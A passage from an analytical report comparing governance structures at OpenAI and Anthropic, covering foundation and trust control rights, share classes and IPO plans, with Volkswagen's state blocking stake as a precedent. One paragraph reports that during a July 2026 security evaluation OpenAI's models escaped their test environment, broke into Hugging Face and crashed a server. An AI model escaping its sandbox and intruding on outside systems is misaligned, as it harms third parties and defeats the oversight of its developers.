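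The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more to the money. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argued that the nonprofit had given up hundreds of billions of dollars along with some of its control. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's board chair, countered in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure kept the mission at the centre and made the foundation one of the best-resourced charities ever.

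The most detailed assessment so far is the one that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. It goes through 20 commitments one by one:

| Finding | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation keeps its Class N shares; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation's approval of the six consent matters; notice to the attorneys general |
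| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the foundation; independent majority |
| Too early to tell | 2 | Second foundation-only director; yearly public report |

The large number of presumptions is the most revealing result. Outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments, mainly because OpenAI has published little about how the arrangements work.

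The doubts about the mission-only rule come largely from an incident in July 2026. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not have to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

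This does not prove that anyone put profit before the mission, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee had heard. But the harm happened during testing, so neither the committee's clearest power, the right to halt releases, nor a government veto over releases could have prevented it.

Staffing is another concern, because the committee's directors are part-time and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation's hires in 2026 included a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and OpenAI said it was looking for an executive director, but those jobs are about running a charity. The critics also pointed out that both directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers.

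Not For Private Gain is a campaign group that reads some ambiguous facts unfavourably. OpenAI does not appear to have answered it directly, but did address one complaint that month. On 9 September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. His appointment met the promise of a second foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline.

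Christiano was also a senior adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The foundation said that as an adviser he would take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations. He does not represent the government on the board, but his appointment is an existing link between the foundation and the government.

### The planned stock market listing

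OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying the company first had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Garfinkle gives 2027 as the new date (*Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

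A listing alone would not end the foundation's rights. It would probably reduce the foundation's percentage ownership, and so would the proposed 5% government stake, especially if those shares came from the foundation's holding. If the new public shares could vote in director elections, the foundation might have to approve issuing them. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

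The table shows who could stop five kinds of decision after OpenAI Group's board made them. The column for other shareholders assumes Delaware's default voting rules.

| Decision | OpenAI Foundation | Other shareholders | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the company | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if holders of half the votes do not support it | 21 days' notice, then a lawsuit |
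| Creating a share class that votes on directors | Yes, by refusing approval | Usually, by voting down the charter amendment | Notice if it materially reduces Class N rights, then a lawsuit |
| Releasing a model | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | No | No notice; possibly a lawsuit against the foundation's directors |
| Changing the mission | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by voting down the charter amendment | 21 days' notice, then a lawsuit |
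| Moving the headquarters out of California | Only by replacing directors | No | California only: notice if the foundation's consent is sought, and a lawsuit over a qualified promise |

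## The rights Anthropic's trust, founders and employees already hold

OpenAI's foundation chooses every director and can refuse the largest transactions. Anthropic divides that power between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, enough to form a majority, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control most shareholder votes. A sale of Anthropic therefore already needs the support of both the board and the founders. If a government could veto sales, its approval would be needed too.

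The government would probably need both groups' cooperation to get its special share, because creating a new class of shares normally takes a charter amendment, which the board must propose and the shareholders must approve.

This structure dates from Anthropic's stock market listing. Trading began on 19 November 2026, and the share sale closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares without general voting rights.

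### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes five classes. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger or the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
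| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes four directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Class T and Class F each consist of one share with no economic rights, much like the British special shares. But they give their holders power through electing directors and casting votes, rather than through a list of decisions that need the holder's consent.

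Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on most decisions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. If a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes are part of the 49.9%.

A government stake would face the same limits. If Anthropic gave the government 5% of its equity, as OpenAI offered to do, the government would get almost no say if the shares were Class N, and roughly 4% of the general vote if they were Class A.

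### How the Trust fills its seats

The Trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026. In October it had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

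Zinner notes that the Trust needs additional approval to fill one of the four seats. If its candidate were rejected, the Trust would have to find someone acceptable or leave the seat empty.

Without that seat, the Trust has three directors, the same number as the general vote elects. If the founders, or directors they had elected, held the approval right, they could deny the Trust its majority by rejecting its candidates. The risk would be much smaller if the right belonged to someone with no stake in which side held the majority.

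The Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and no shareholder or public official has a vote. With four trustees in office, an appointment takes three votes, so a two-two split would leave the fifth seat empty.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, so the notice gives her a chance to object to the appointment but no power to block it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

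Four people were serving as trustees when Anthropic filed for its listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

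Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair. The trustees' experience may equip them to judge a chief executive or a merger, but they would probably depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

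Several trustees know the federal government well. Stubbs, for example, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise it on national security. But none of the trustees represents the government on the Trust, and a future administration would have no say in who succeeds them.

### When the board ties

One board seat was empty in October, leaving six directors, three from the Trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie with an extra vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

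If the three Trust directors opposed a large acquisition and the other three directors supported it, the tied proposal would ordinarily fail. Under this rule, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could vote a second time and pass it by four votes to three. He could not use the extra vote to save his job, but he might not need it, because a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway.

It is not certain that the charter adopted for the listing keeps the rule. If it does, a vacancy among the Trust's directors can give the chief executive's side a majority; otherwise, the vacancy leads to stalemate. The Trust can avoid both outcomes by keeping all four seats filled, but someone could prevent this by refusing to approve its candidate for the restricted seat.

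### The founders' share

The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 that the Class A shares carry together. Issuing more Class A shares increases Class F's votes, so the founders' majority does not shrink. According to the filing, the votes of Class A holders will not usually change the result (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

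The share gives the founders a veto over mergers and most charter amendments, since both normally need a majority of all votes. It also lets them elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two of those directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders therefore took control of the third seat from the investors, while the Trust kept its four seats.

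The founders cannot act without the board. If they wanted to merge with a rival and the four Trust directors disagreed, the merger would never reach a shareholder vote. If the Trust directors wanted the merger and the founders did not, the board could approve it by four votes to three, but the founders would then defeat it in the shareholder vote.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A shares, so the Class A shareholders in effect decide. For example, if the founders were divided over a merger that holders of 60% of Class A shares supported, 60% of the Class F votes would also go in favour, and the merger would pass with 60% overall.

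The founders would still have some influence in that case, because they are Class A shareholders too. Each owns about 240 million shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The founders will lose little power by giving away their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and could donate as much as 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. They would therefore depend less on the share price than most controlling shareholders do, which may help if safety and profit conflict. However, a founder could also help make a very costly decision while bearing little of the loss.

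Class F lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require five of the seven to leave. Until then, the share keeps its full 50.1% of the vote, however few founders remain. With three left, two would be a majority and could cast more votes than all the other shareholders combined.

After Class F lapses, the Class A shareholders will decide the general vote. The board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers because a buyer has to win several annual elections to replace everyone. At Anthropic, a buyer who won every Class A vote would still control only three seats. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once Class F lapses.

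A special share with no end date would outlast this change. At first, the government would negotiate mainly with the founders, who can defeat a transaction in a single vote. Later it would deal with the Trust's directors and many public shareholders, and no other single holder would have a veto.

### Employees and the power to overrule the Trust

Employees' Class E shares have no economic value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, describes the final version as a vote on "specified protections".

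The Trust's own power appears to be the most important of these matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This implies that the founders cannot do it alone, even with 50.1% of the general vote.

Employees seem to have taken over a role that investors used to play. Under the charter in force in 2025, there were two ways to override the Trust. One required holders of 85% of the voting shares. The other required the support of three groups at once:

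- 75% of the founders' shares;
- half of the Series A preferred shares, which went to Anthropic's earliest major investors;
- 75% of the other preferred shares with votes.

The founders therefore needed investors to agree before they could use the second route. Now they need employees.

Employees have some advantages as a check on the founders. They know more than outside investors about how Anthropic handles safety, and many of them presumably joined because of its mission. But the founders run the company, so they have a great deal of influence over who works there and gets promoted. Many employees also own shares that would lose value if the Trust held back a profitable model.

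In the closest precedent, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. A vote at Anthropic might go differently, particularly if the founders were trying to weaken a safety measure, but the Trust should not count on employees to side with it against a popular chief executive. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect the Trust far better than requiring a simple majority.

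Delaware law is an obstacle to the override because it ordinarily gives each class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would reduce that class's rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could vote no. The charter before the listing allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. loops inferred that any way of removing the Trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees.

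Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends or passes to someone else, with the stated aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. This safeguard is fairly weak, because the new holder could elect four directors who understood the mission very differently.

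A government veto over changes to the Trust would guard against a hostile override, but it would also protect trustees who had stopped doing their job.

### Advance notice and the limits of the Trust's role

Before the listing, the charter required that the Trust get advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares.

If the Trust were notified that Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, the trustees could ask their directors to vote against the plan and replace any who refused. This would work only if the notice came early enough and the board had a vote on the plan. Stopping a transfer of shares would be harder, since investors can often sell to each other without asking the board.

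Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. That is true of the four directors, who together can vote down anything that needs board approval, but less accurate for the trustees themselves. According to the prospectus, the trustees can give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy.

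Directors have their own legal duties to the company, so in a dispute they could not simply follow the trustees' instructions. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but a replacement would need time to understand the issue and might reach the same conclusion.

Outsiders knew little about the rules that bind the trustees until shortly before the listing. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops thought the voting agreement might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On 22 October Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. The prospectus has since disclosed at least some of them, including how trustees are chosen, how long they serve, whom they must notify and what they have no authority to do.

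### The debate over whether the Trust is powerless

Some observers long suspected that the Trust had little real power. Anthropic had disclosed that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large they had to be. If Amazon and Google had held enough votes, they might have been able to abolish it, and both had a strong interest in fast growth.

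In June 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from Delaware. Its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the voting thresholds and noted that changes to the articles on the Trust also needed the support of 75% of the board. The blogger found this mildly reassuring but thought the main concerns still stood.

A later version of the charter allowed a private agreement with investors to list decisions that needed the support of either the investors' own director or 61% of the board. The Trust was originally due to elect three of the five directors, which is only 60%, so its directors might have been unable to take some major decisions alone. By October 2026 Anthropic had removed this rule.

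The 2026 filings settled much of the argument over how strong the Trust is. It is considerably stronger than its critics feared, because it has the right to choose most of the board, and Amazon and Google have no general votes to use against it. The threat to its power comes from founders and employees acting together. It is therefore still weaker than the OpenAI Foundation, which no combination of founders and employees can overrule.

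Share classes do not determine whether the trustees would use their power against the founders. By early October, the trustees had left a board seat empty for about five months, even though a tie-breaking rule favoured the chief executive. They may have had good reasons for the delay, but a body determined to protect its majority would probably have filled the seat sooner.

### Who could stop what

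Anthropic has fewer people outside its board who can stop a decision about safety than OpenAI does. Its board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. But the committee gets its authority from the board, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have no role at Anthropic comparable to the one they have at OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic.

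The table covers the same five decisions as the OpenAI table. It again assumes that the board has approved them and that Delaware's default voting rules apply. The entries for employees are inferences from the limited purpose of Class E.

| Decision | Trust | Founders | Employees | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the company | Only by replacing directors before the deal is binding | Yes, by voting Class F against it | Probably not | Only if the founders cannot agree |
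| Creating a share class that votes on directors | Yes, if it would reduce the Trust's own right to elect them | Yes, by voting down the charter amendment | Possibly, if it changes the Trust's powers | Only if the founders cannot agree |
| Releasing a model | Only by replacing directors in time | Not as shareholders, but they run the company | No | No |
| Changing the mission | Only by replacing directors | Yes, by voting down the charter amendment | Possibly, if the mission is a protected matter | Only if the founders cannot agree |
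| Moving the headquarters out of California | Only by replacing directors | Not as shareholders, but they run the company | Probably not | No |

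## Volkswagen: a state's blocking stake beside a controlling family

No AI lab has yet had to answer to both a government shareholder and a controller with a mission, so evidence on how such an arrangement works has to come from other industries. Volkswagen has one of the longest records. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the carmaker's votes. The Porsche and Piëch families hold 53.3% through an investment company called Porsche SE, and Qatar holds 17%, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?*. The families can win any shareholder vote that takes a simple majority, but Lower Saxony can block mergers, spin-offs and most changes to the articles of association, because a law written for Volkswagen alone requires an unusually large majority for them.

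### The 1960 settlement

A Nazi organisation, the German Labour Front, founded Volkswagen in the 1930s. The Allies dissolved the Labour Front after the war, which left the company without a clear owner. Both the West German federal government and Lower Saxony, where the main factory stands, claimed it. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Regelung der Rechtsverhältnisse bei der Volkswagenwerk Gesellschaft*, a Bundestag bill from Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's party, proposed to settle the ownership dispute and sell the shares to private investors.

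The central clause of the 1959 contract between the federal government and Lower Saxony, *§ 5 VwGmbHVtr* (gesetze.legal), let each government send two members to Volkswagen's supervisory board. In large German companies, a management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the managers and approves their biggest decisions. The clause also required the most important shareholder resolutions to win more than 80% of the capital represented at the vote. Lower Saxony's members promised to back a federal nominee for chairman.

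Parliament put most of these terms into the Volkswagen Law of 21 July 1960. The public bought 60% of the shares, and the two governments kept 20% each. The political scientists Schmid and Buhr, who reprint the law, see it as a renewed commitment to running the company for the common good. It had four main rules:

- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
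- Resolutions that ordinarily need three quarters of the capital represented at the vote needed more than four fifths.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two supervisory directors for as long as they owned any shares.
- Building or moving a factory needed the approval of two thirds of the supervisory board.

The cap on votes was the strongest protection against a takeover. Someone who bought half of Volkswagen would have had no more votes than Lower Saxony. The federal government sold its shares in the 1980s, but Lower Saxony kept its own.

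### Why 20% is enough to block

A blocking minority is a holding just large enough to defeat a resolution of this kind. In an ordinary German company it takes more than 25% of the votes present. At Volkswagen exactly 20% is enough, because the law requires more than four fifths of the votes to pass a resolution. If every shareholder votes and only Lower Saxony, with 20%, objects, the other 80% make up exactly four fifths and the resolution fails. It would pass if the law required "at least four fifths".

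Turnout matters because the law counts only the capital represented at the vote. If Lower Saxony owns a fraction *s* of all voting shares and turnout is *t*, its fraction of the votes present is *s*/*t*. It can block under the Volkswagen Law when *s*/*t* is at least 20%, and under the ordinary rule only when *s*/*t* is above 25%. For a stake of 20%, the results are:

| Turnout | Lower Saxony's share of votes present | Blocks under the Volkswagen Law | Blocks under the ordinary rule |
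|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 22.2% | Yes | No |
| 80% | 25.0% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 28.6% | Yes | Yes |

The special rule therefore makes a difference only when turnout is 80% or more. When small investors owned most of Volkswagen, many of them presumably stayed away from shareholder meetings, so Lower Saxony could often have blocked a resolution without any special law. It now needs the law, because if Porsche SE, Qatar and Lower Saxony all vote, turnout is at least 90.3% and the state has at most 22.1% of the votes present.

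Lower Saxony can sell almost none of its shares without risking its veto, because a 19.9% stake could not block a resolution alone at full turnout. The state could sell more before losing its board seats. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024* explains that the company's articles let the state appoint two supervisory directors while it owns at least 15% of the ordinary shares. But with 15%, it could block a resolution alone only if turnout were 75% or less.

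The rule gives Porsche SE the same veto as the state, and would give it to any private investor who acquired a fifth of the votes.

### The two court rulings

The European Commission took Germany to the European Court of Justice in 2005, arguing that the law deterred investors from other countries and so breached EU rules on the free movement of capital. The Court largely agreed on 23 October 2007, in case C-112/05. According to its summary, *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the Court objected to the combination of the 20% cap on votes and the 20% blocking minority, and to the governments' right to appoint directors.

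The Court objected that the law gave public authorities influence out of proportion to their investment. A fifth of the shares was enough to block any major decision, and the voting cap kept anyone else from building a larger block of votes to counter it. Germany replied that the law only recorded the 1959 bargain, but the Court held that a bargain becomes a state measure once parliament enacts it. Germany also argued that the rules protected workers and small shareholders. The Court was not persuaded that this required giving public authorities a permanently stronger position than other investors.

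Germany changed the law as little as it could. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008), repealed the cap and the right to appoint directors but kept the four-fifths rule. The government argued that the Court had condemned the combined effect of the cap and the four-fifths rule, which repealing the cap would end. The bill also kept the two-thirds rule on factories, because the Commission had not challenged it.

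The Commission complained that the draft kept the 20% blocking minority and that Volkswagen's own articles contained equivalent rules, EUbusiness reported. It sued again in 2012, in case C-95/12. A paper from the Landtag Niedersachsen, Lower Saxony's parliament, describes the Commission's arguments as essentially the old ones, plus a demand to change the articles and a threat of heavy fines.

The Court dismissed the second case on 22 October 2013. It agreed with Germany that the earlier judgment had faulted the four-fifths rule only in combination with the cap. Since the cap was gone, Germany had complied. The second case was only about whether Germany had obeyed the first ruling, so the Court never decided whether a four-fifths rule on its own restricts the movement of capital.

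### Porsche's attempt to take full control

Porsche, then an independent sports-car maker that the two families controlled, began buying Volkswagen shares in 2005. In October 2008 it disclosed that it owned 42.6% of the voting shares and held options linked to another 31.5%. It wanted to reach 75% in 2009 and then sign a domination agreement, a contract that lets a German parent company give orders to its subsidiary and take its profits.

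A domination agreement ordinarily needs three quarters of the capital represented at the vote, so 75% would have been enough at most companies. At Volkswagen the agreement needed more than 80%, and Porsche would have had no more than 80% even if it had bought every share that Lower Saxony didn't own. The plan could work only if the four-fifths rule were removed or Lower Saxony dropped its opposition.

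Porsche ran out of money before anyone could test this. It had borrowed to buy the shares, lenders pulled back during the financial crisis, and its debt rose to more than €10 billion, according to RTTNews. Porsche passed 50% of Volkswagen's votes in January 2009, but its stake grew little after that. By the end of that year Volkswagen was buying Porsche's car business, and Qatar had become a large shareholder.

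Debt therefore did more than the four-fifths rule to defeat the attempt. With about 51% of the votes, Porsche could not have forced through a domination agreement even under the ordinary three-quarters rule. If only Porsche and Lower Saxony had voted, Porsche would have had about 72% of the votes present. It needed at least 60% of all votes to overcome Lower Saxony's opposition, and more if other shareholders also opposed it. Buying the extra shares would have cost billions that Porsche did not have.

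But the four-fifths rule probably made Porsche's debt harder to manage. Volkswagen had large cash reserves, and a domination agreement would have given Porsche access to them. As long as Lower Saxony could block the agreement, lenders had little reason to count on that money.

The rule also did not stop Porsche from buying a majority. Under the old cap, Porsche's 51% would have carried no more votes than Lower Saxony's 20%, but Germany repealed the cap only weeks before Porsche passed 50%. Lower Saxony kept a veto over a complete merger of the two businesses, while ordinary control passed to the families, who still have it.

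Lower Saxony kept its position through the affair. In December 2009 Volkswagen's shareholders wrote the state's right to appoint two directors and the four-fifths rule into the company's articles. These were roughly the provisions the Court had struck out of the law two years earlier. The change needed a majority of more than four fifths, so it could not have passed against Porsche's wishes. Shareholder-adopted articles are harder for the Commission to attack than a statute, but they are also easier to change. If parliament repealed the law, the articles would still protect Lower Saxony, because amending them takes the same majority.

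### Bargaining over the factories

Most of the conflict since then has been about jobs and factories, where Lower Saxony's board seats are more useful than its blocking minority. Closing a factory is a management decision that may need the supervisory board's approval but ordinarily doesn't need the shareholders'.

The supervisory board has 20 seats. Workers' representatives hold ten, Lower Saxony two and the other shareholders eight. If Lower Saxony votes with the other shareholders, the board splits ten to ten and the chairman, who comes from the shareholders' side, can break the tie. If it votes with the workers, they win twelve to eight. The state can therefore decide most disputes between the families and the workers.

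The two-thirds rule on factories mainly protects the workers. With a full board, building or moving a plant needs 14 votes, so the ten workers' representatives can block it on their own, while Lower Saxony's two directors cannot. The law mentions building and moving plants but not closing them. Shutting a German factory and shifting its models elsewhere might count as a move, but a plain closure might not.

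In December 2024, after months of talks and warning strikes, management and unions agreed to cut up to 35,000 jobs in Germany, according to a timeline on Euronext. The whole group planned to cut about 50,000 jobs by 2030. The deal avoided immediate closures of large plants, though Volkswagen stopped making cars at its small Dresden factory in December 2025. In 2025 the company also fell to third place in China, once its most profitable market.

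In June 2026, news of a much harsher plan leaked. It could double the job cuts, shut four plants, and move the passenger-car and components businesses into separate legal entities. The supervisory board rejected management's proposals in July (Fortune, 2026). The workers and Lower Saxony then put forward their own plans, which both largely opposed layoffs and closures.

#### The ways round the state

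People familiar with the matter told Reuters that management might respond by calling an extraordinary shareholder meeting and asking investors to approve the plan, bypassing the board. The plan's opponents would have fewer votes there, because workers have no vote at such a meeting and Lower Saxony has only its 20%.

Management had a possible way around the four-fifths rule. Article 111 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act lets managers take a proposal to shareholders if the supervisory board refuses its consent. Approval then requires three quarters of the votes cast, and a company's articles of association cannot require more. It was uncertain whether this would have worked. Article 111 would override Volkswagen's articles of association, but Lower Saxony could have argued that the Volkswagen Law still applied because it is a statute. Management could have replied that the Volkswagen Law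 raises majorities measured in capital, while the majority in Article 111 is measured in votes. Reuters noted that the move could set off a long legal dispute.

The vote would also have been close. If everyone voted, management needed 75 percentage points from the 80 that did not belong to Lower Saxony. Porsche SE and Qatar together held 70.3%, so management would have needed both of them and about half of the remaining investors' votes.

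Another possible way to avoid the state's veto was to move the core Volkswagen brand into a new subsidiary. The veto applies to the parent company, so the subsidiary's decisions might have escaped it, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Überraschende Einigung bei VW* explained. But creating the subsidiary was itself the sort of major transaction that the Volkswagen Law covers. Management was therefore considering separate shareholder votes, so that a defeat on the carve-out would not block the rest of the plan.

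*Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that Lower Saxony's government publicly warned the company against circumventing its rights. The government had political reasons to fight, because two of the four threatened plants, Emden and Hanover, are in the state, which votes in 2027. But its premier, Olaf Lies, also sits on the supervisory board, where directors are personally liable if they fail to act in the company's interest. He was accountable both to voters who wanted to keep the plants and to a company whose position was weakening.

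#### The September 2026 agreement

The board approved a revised plan unanimously on 3 September. According to Volkswagen, it includes:

- a reduction of about 50,000 jobs worldwide, on top of those already planned;
- an acknowledgement that the company cannot currently secure competitive production for Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm beyond dates between 2031 and 2034;
- a study of other uses for those four plants, and a plan for all European factories by the end of June 2027;
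- a narrower list of decisions that need the supervisory board's approval.

Amann, Steitz and Dey reported in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* that the threat of a shareholder meeting had receded and nobody mentioned the carve-out any more. Volkswagen's shares closed 7.9% higher. The analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer compared the deal to a ceasefire rather than peace.

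Management and the families seem to have got more of what they wanted. ntv's *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026) concluded that the workers had given up a lot and that the chief executive, Oliver Blume, had won. Wolfgang Porsche, who chairs the families' company, called the decision "both necessary and right" in a statement from Porsche SE (2026). Lies expected about 25,000 of the lost jobs to be in Germany.

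Lower Saxony and the workers gained time, a search for alternatives and an end to the carve-out for now. In exchange, they accepted job cuts they had opposed and agreed to narrow the approval rights that had let them reject the plan in July. The narrower rights may hurt them most in the long run. As at other large German companies, only measures of material significance for the whole group will need the board's approval. If closing a single factory falls below that threshold, the workers and the state will have no formal way to stop it, despite their board majority.

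The four-fifths rule mattered even though shareholders never voted. It made proceeding without a deal slow and legally risky for management. But refusing a deal was also risky for Lower Saxony, because there might have been a way around the rule, so both sides had a reason to settle before a court ruled.

Four days later, the state tried another way of saving jobs. Volkswagen (2026) announced an agreement on the possible sale of its Osnabrück plant, where car production was due to end as early as 2027. The investment firm Aurelius would take a majority stake, and Lower Saxony would join it as an owner. Their first project, with the Israeli arms maker Rafael, would be in air defence. Because a veto can delay a factory's closure but can't give it new products to make, Lower Saxony had to become a part-owner to help bring about the outcome it wanted.

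### The Volkswagen Foundation

The 1960 settlement also created a charity to fund research, now called the Volkswagen Foundation. Schmid and Buhr explain that it received the proceeds of the share sale and a claim on future profits from the shares that the two governments kept. Lower Saxony still owns and votes its shares, but it passes dividends from many of them to the foundation.

Despite its name, the foundation does not control Volkswagen. Its claim on dividends is closer to a right to royalties. It appoints none of the company's directors, has no veto over company decisions, and cannot tell Lower Saxony how to vote. After the diesel emissions scandal, Volkswagen cut its dividend from €4.80 per ordinary share for 2014 to €0.11 for 2015. That reduced the foundation's income from dividends, and its claim gave it no say over the cheating or the cut.

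This is the reverse of the arrangement at Anthropic, where the Trust elects most of the board but has no claim on profits. The OpenAI Foundation has both control and a large financial interest. It is closer to the foundations behind several Danish and German companies, which control those companies mostly through voting shares.

The Volkswagen Foundation is still a useful model for American proposals for a public AI fund. It shows that a government can hold a company's shares for decades while a separate body receives and spends much of the income. A public AI fund could separate the income from control in the same way. This would only partly answer the worry that governments regulate a company too gently when they profit from it, because Lower Saxony's politicians still care about Volkswagen's jobs and taxes.

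### What carries over to an AI lab

A designer can learn most from the attempts to get round Lower Saxony. When opponents had enough votes to stop management in one body, management looked for another body or legal entity where those opponents lacked the votes. An AI lab could do the same. If a special share covered only the parent company, it might lose much of its force once the lab moved its models and researchers into a subsidiary. To prevent this, such a transfer would have to be among the decisions that require consent, as the carve-out probably was at Volkswagen.

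Lower Saxony influenced the fate of the factories because it had two directors and the workers had ten. A US government with only a special share would have no directors of its own and no worker directors as allies. American companies rarely have workers' representatives on their boards, and Anthropic's employees vote as a class only on limited matters. The Volkswagen example probably makes a government's veto look stronger than it would be at either lab.

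Volkswagen's percentages would not work at the AI labs. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a fifth of the company would cost about $170 billion. At Anthropic, a fifth of the Class A shares would carry only about 10% of the general vote, because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1%, so the government could not block anything alone even under a copy of the four-fifths rule. A special share avoids these problems because the named holder's consent is required whatever the turnout and however many shares the company issues later.

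But Lower Saxony's large stake may also have made the state easier to deal with. If Volkswagen declined, the state would lose share value, jobs and tax revenue, so it had reasons to accept a painful plan. A government with only a special share in an AI lab would have no investment to protect, and so one less reason to compromise. It might still want the lab to succeed for other reasons, such as competition with China, but those would not necessarily make it more flexible.

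The European rulings would not bind an American government, because they rest on EU rules about capital. But Lower Saxony lost its statutory right to appoint directors and later regained it through a shareholder vote, so a right in a special share may survive a challenge if the company's owners accept it, even where a right imposed by law would not.

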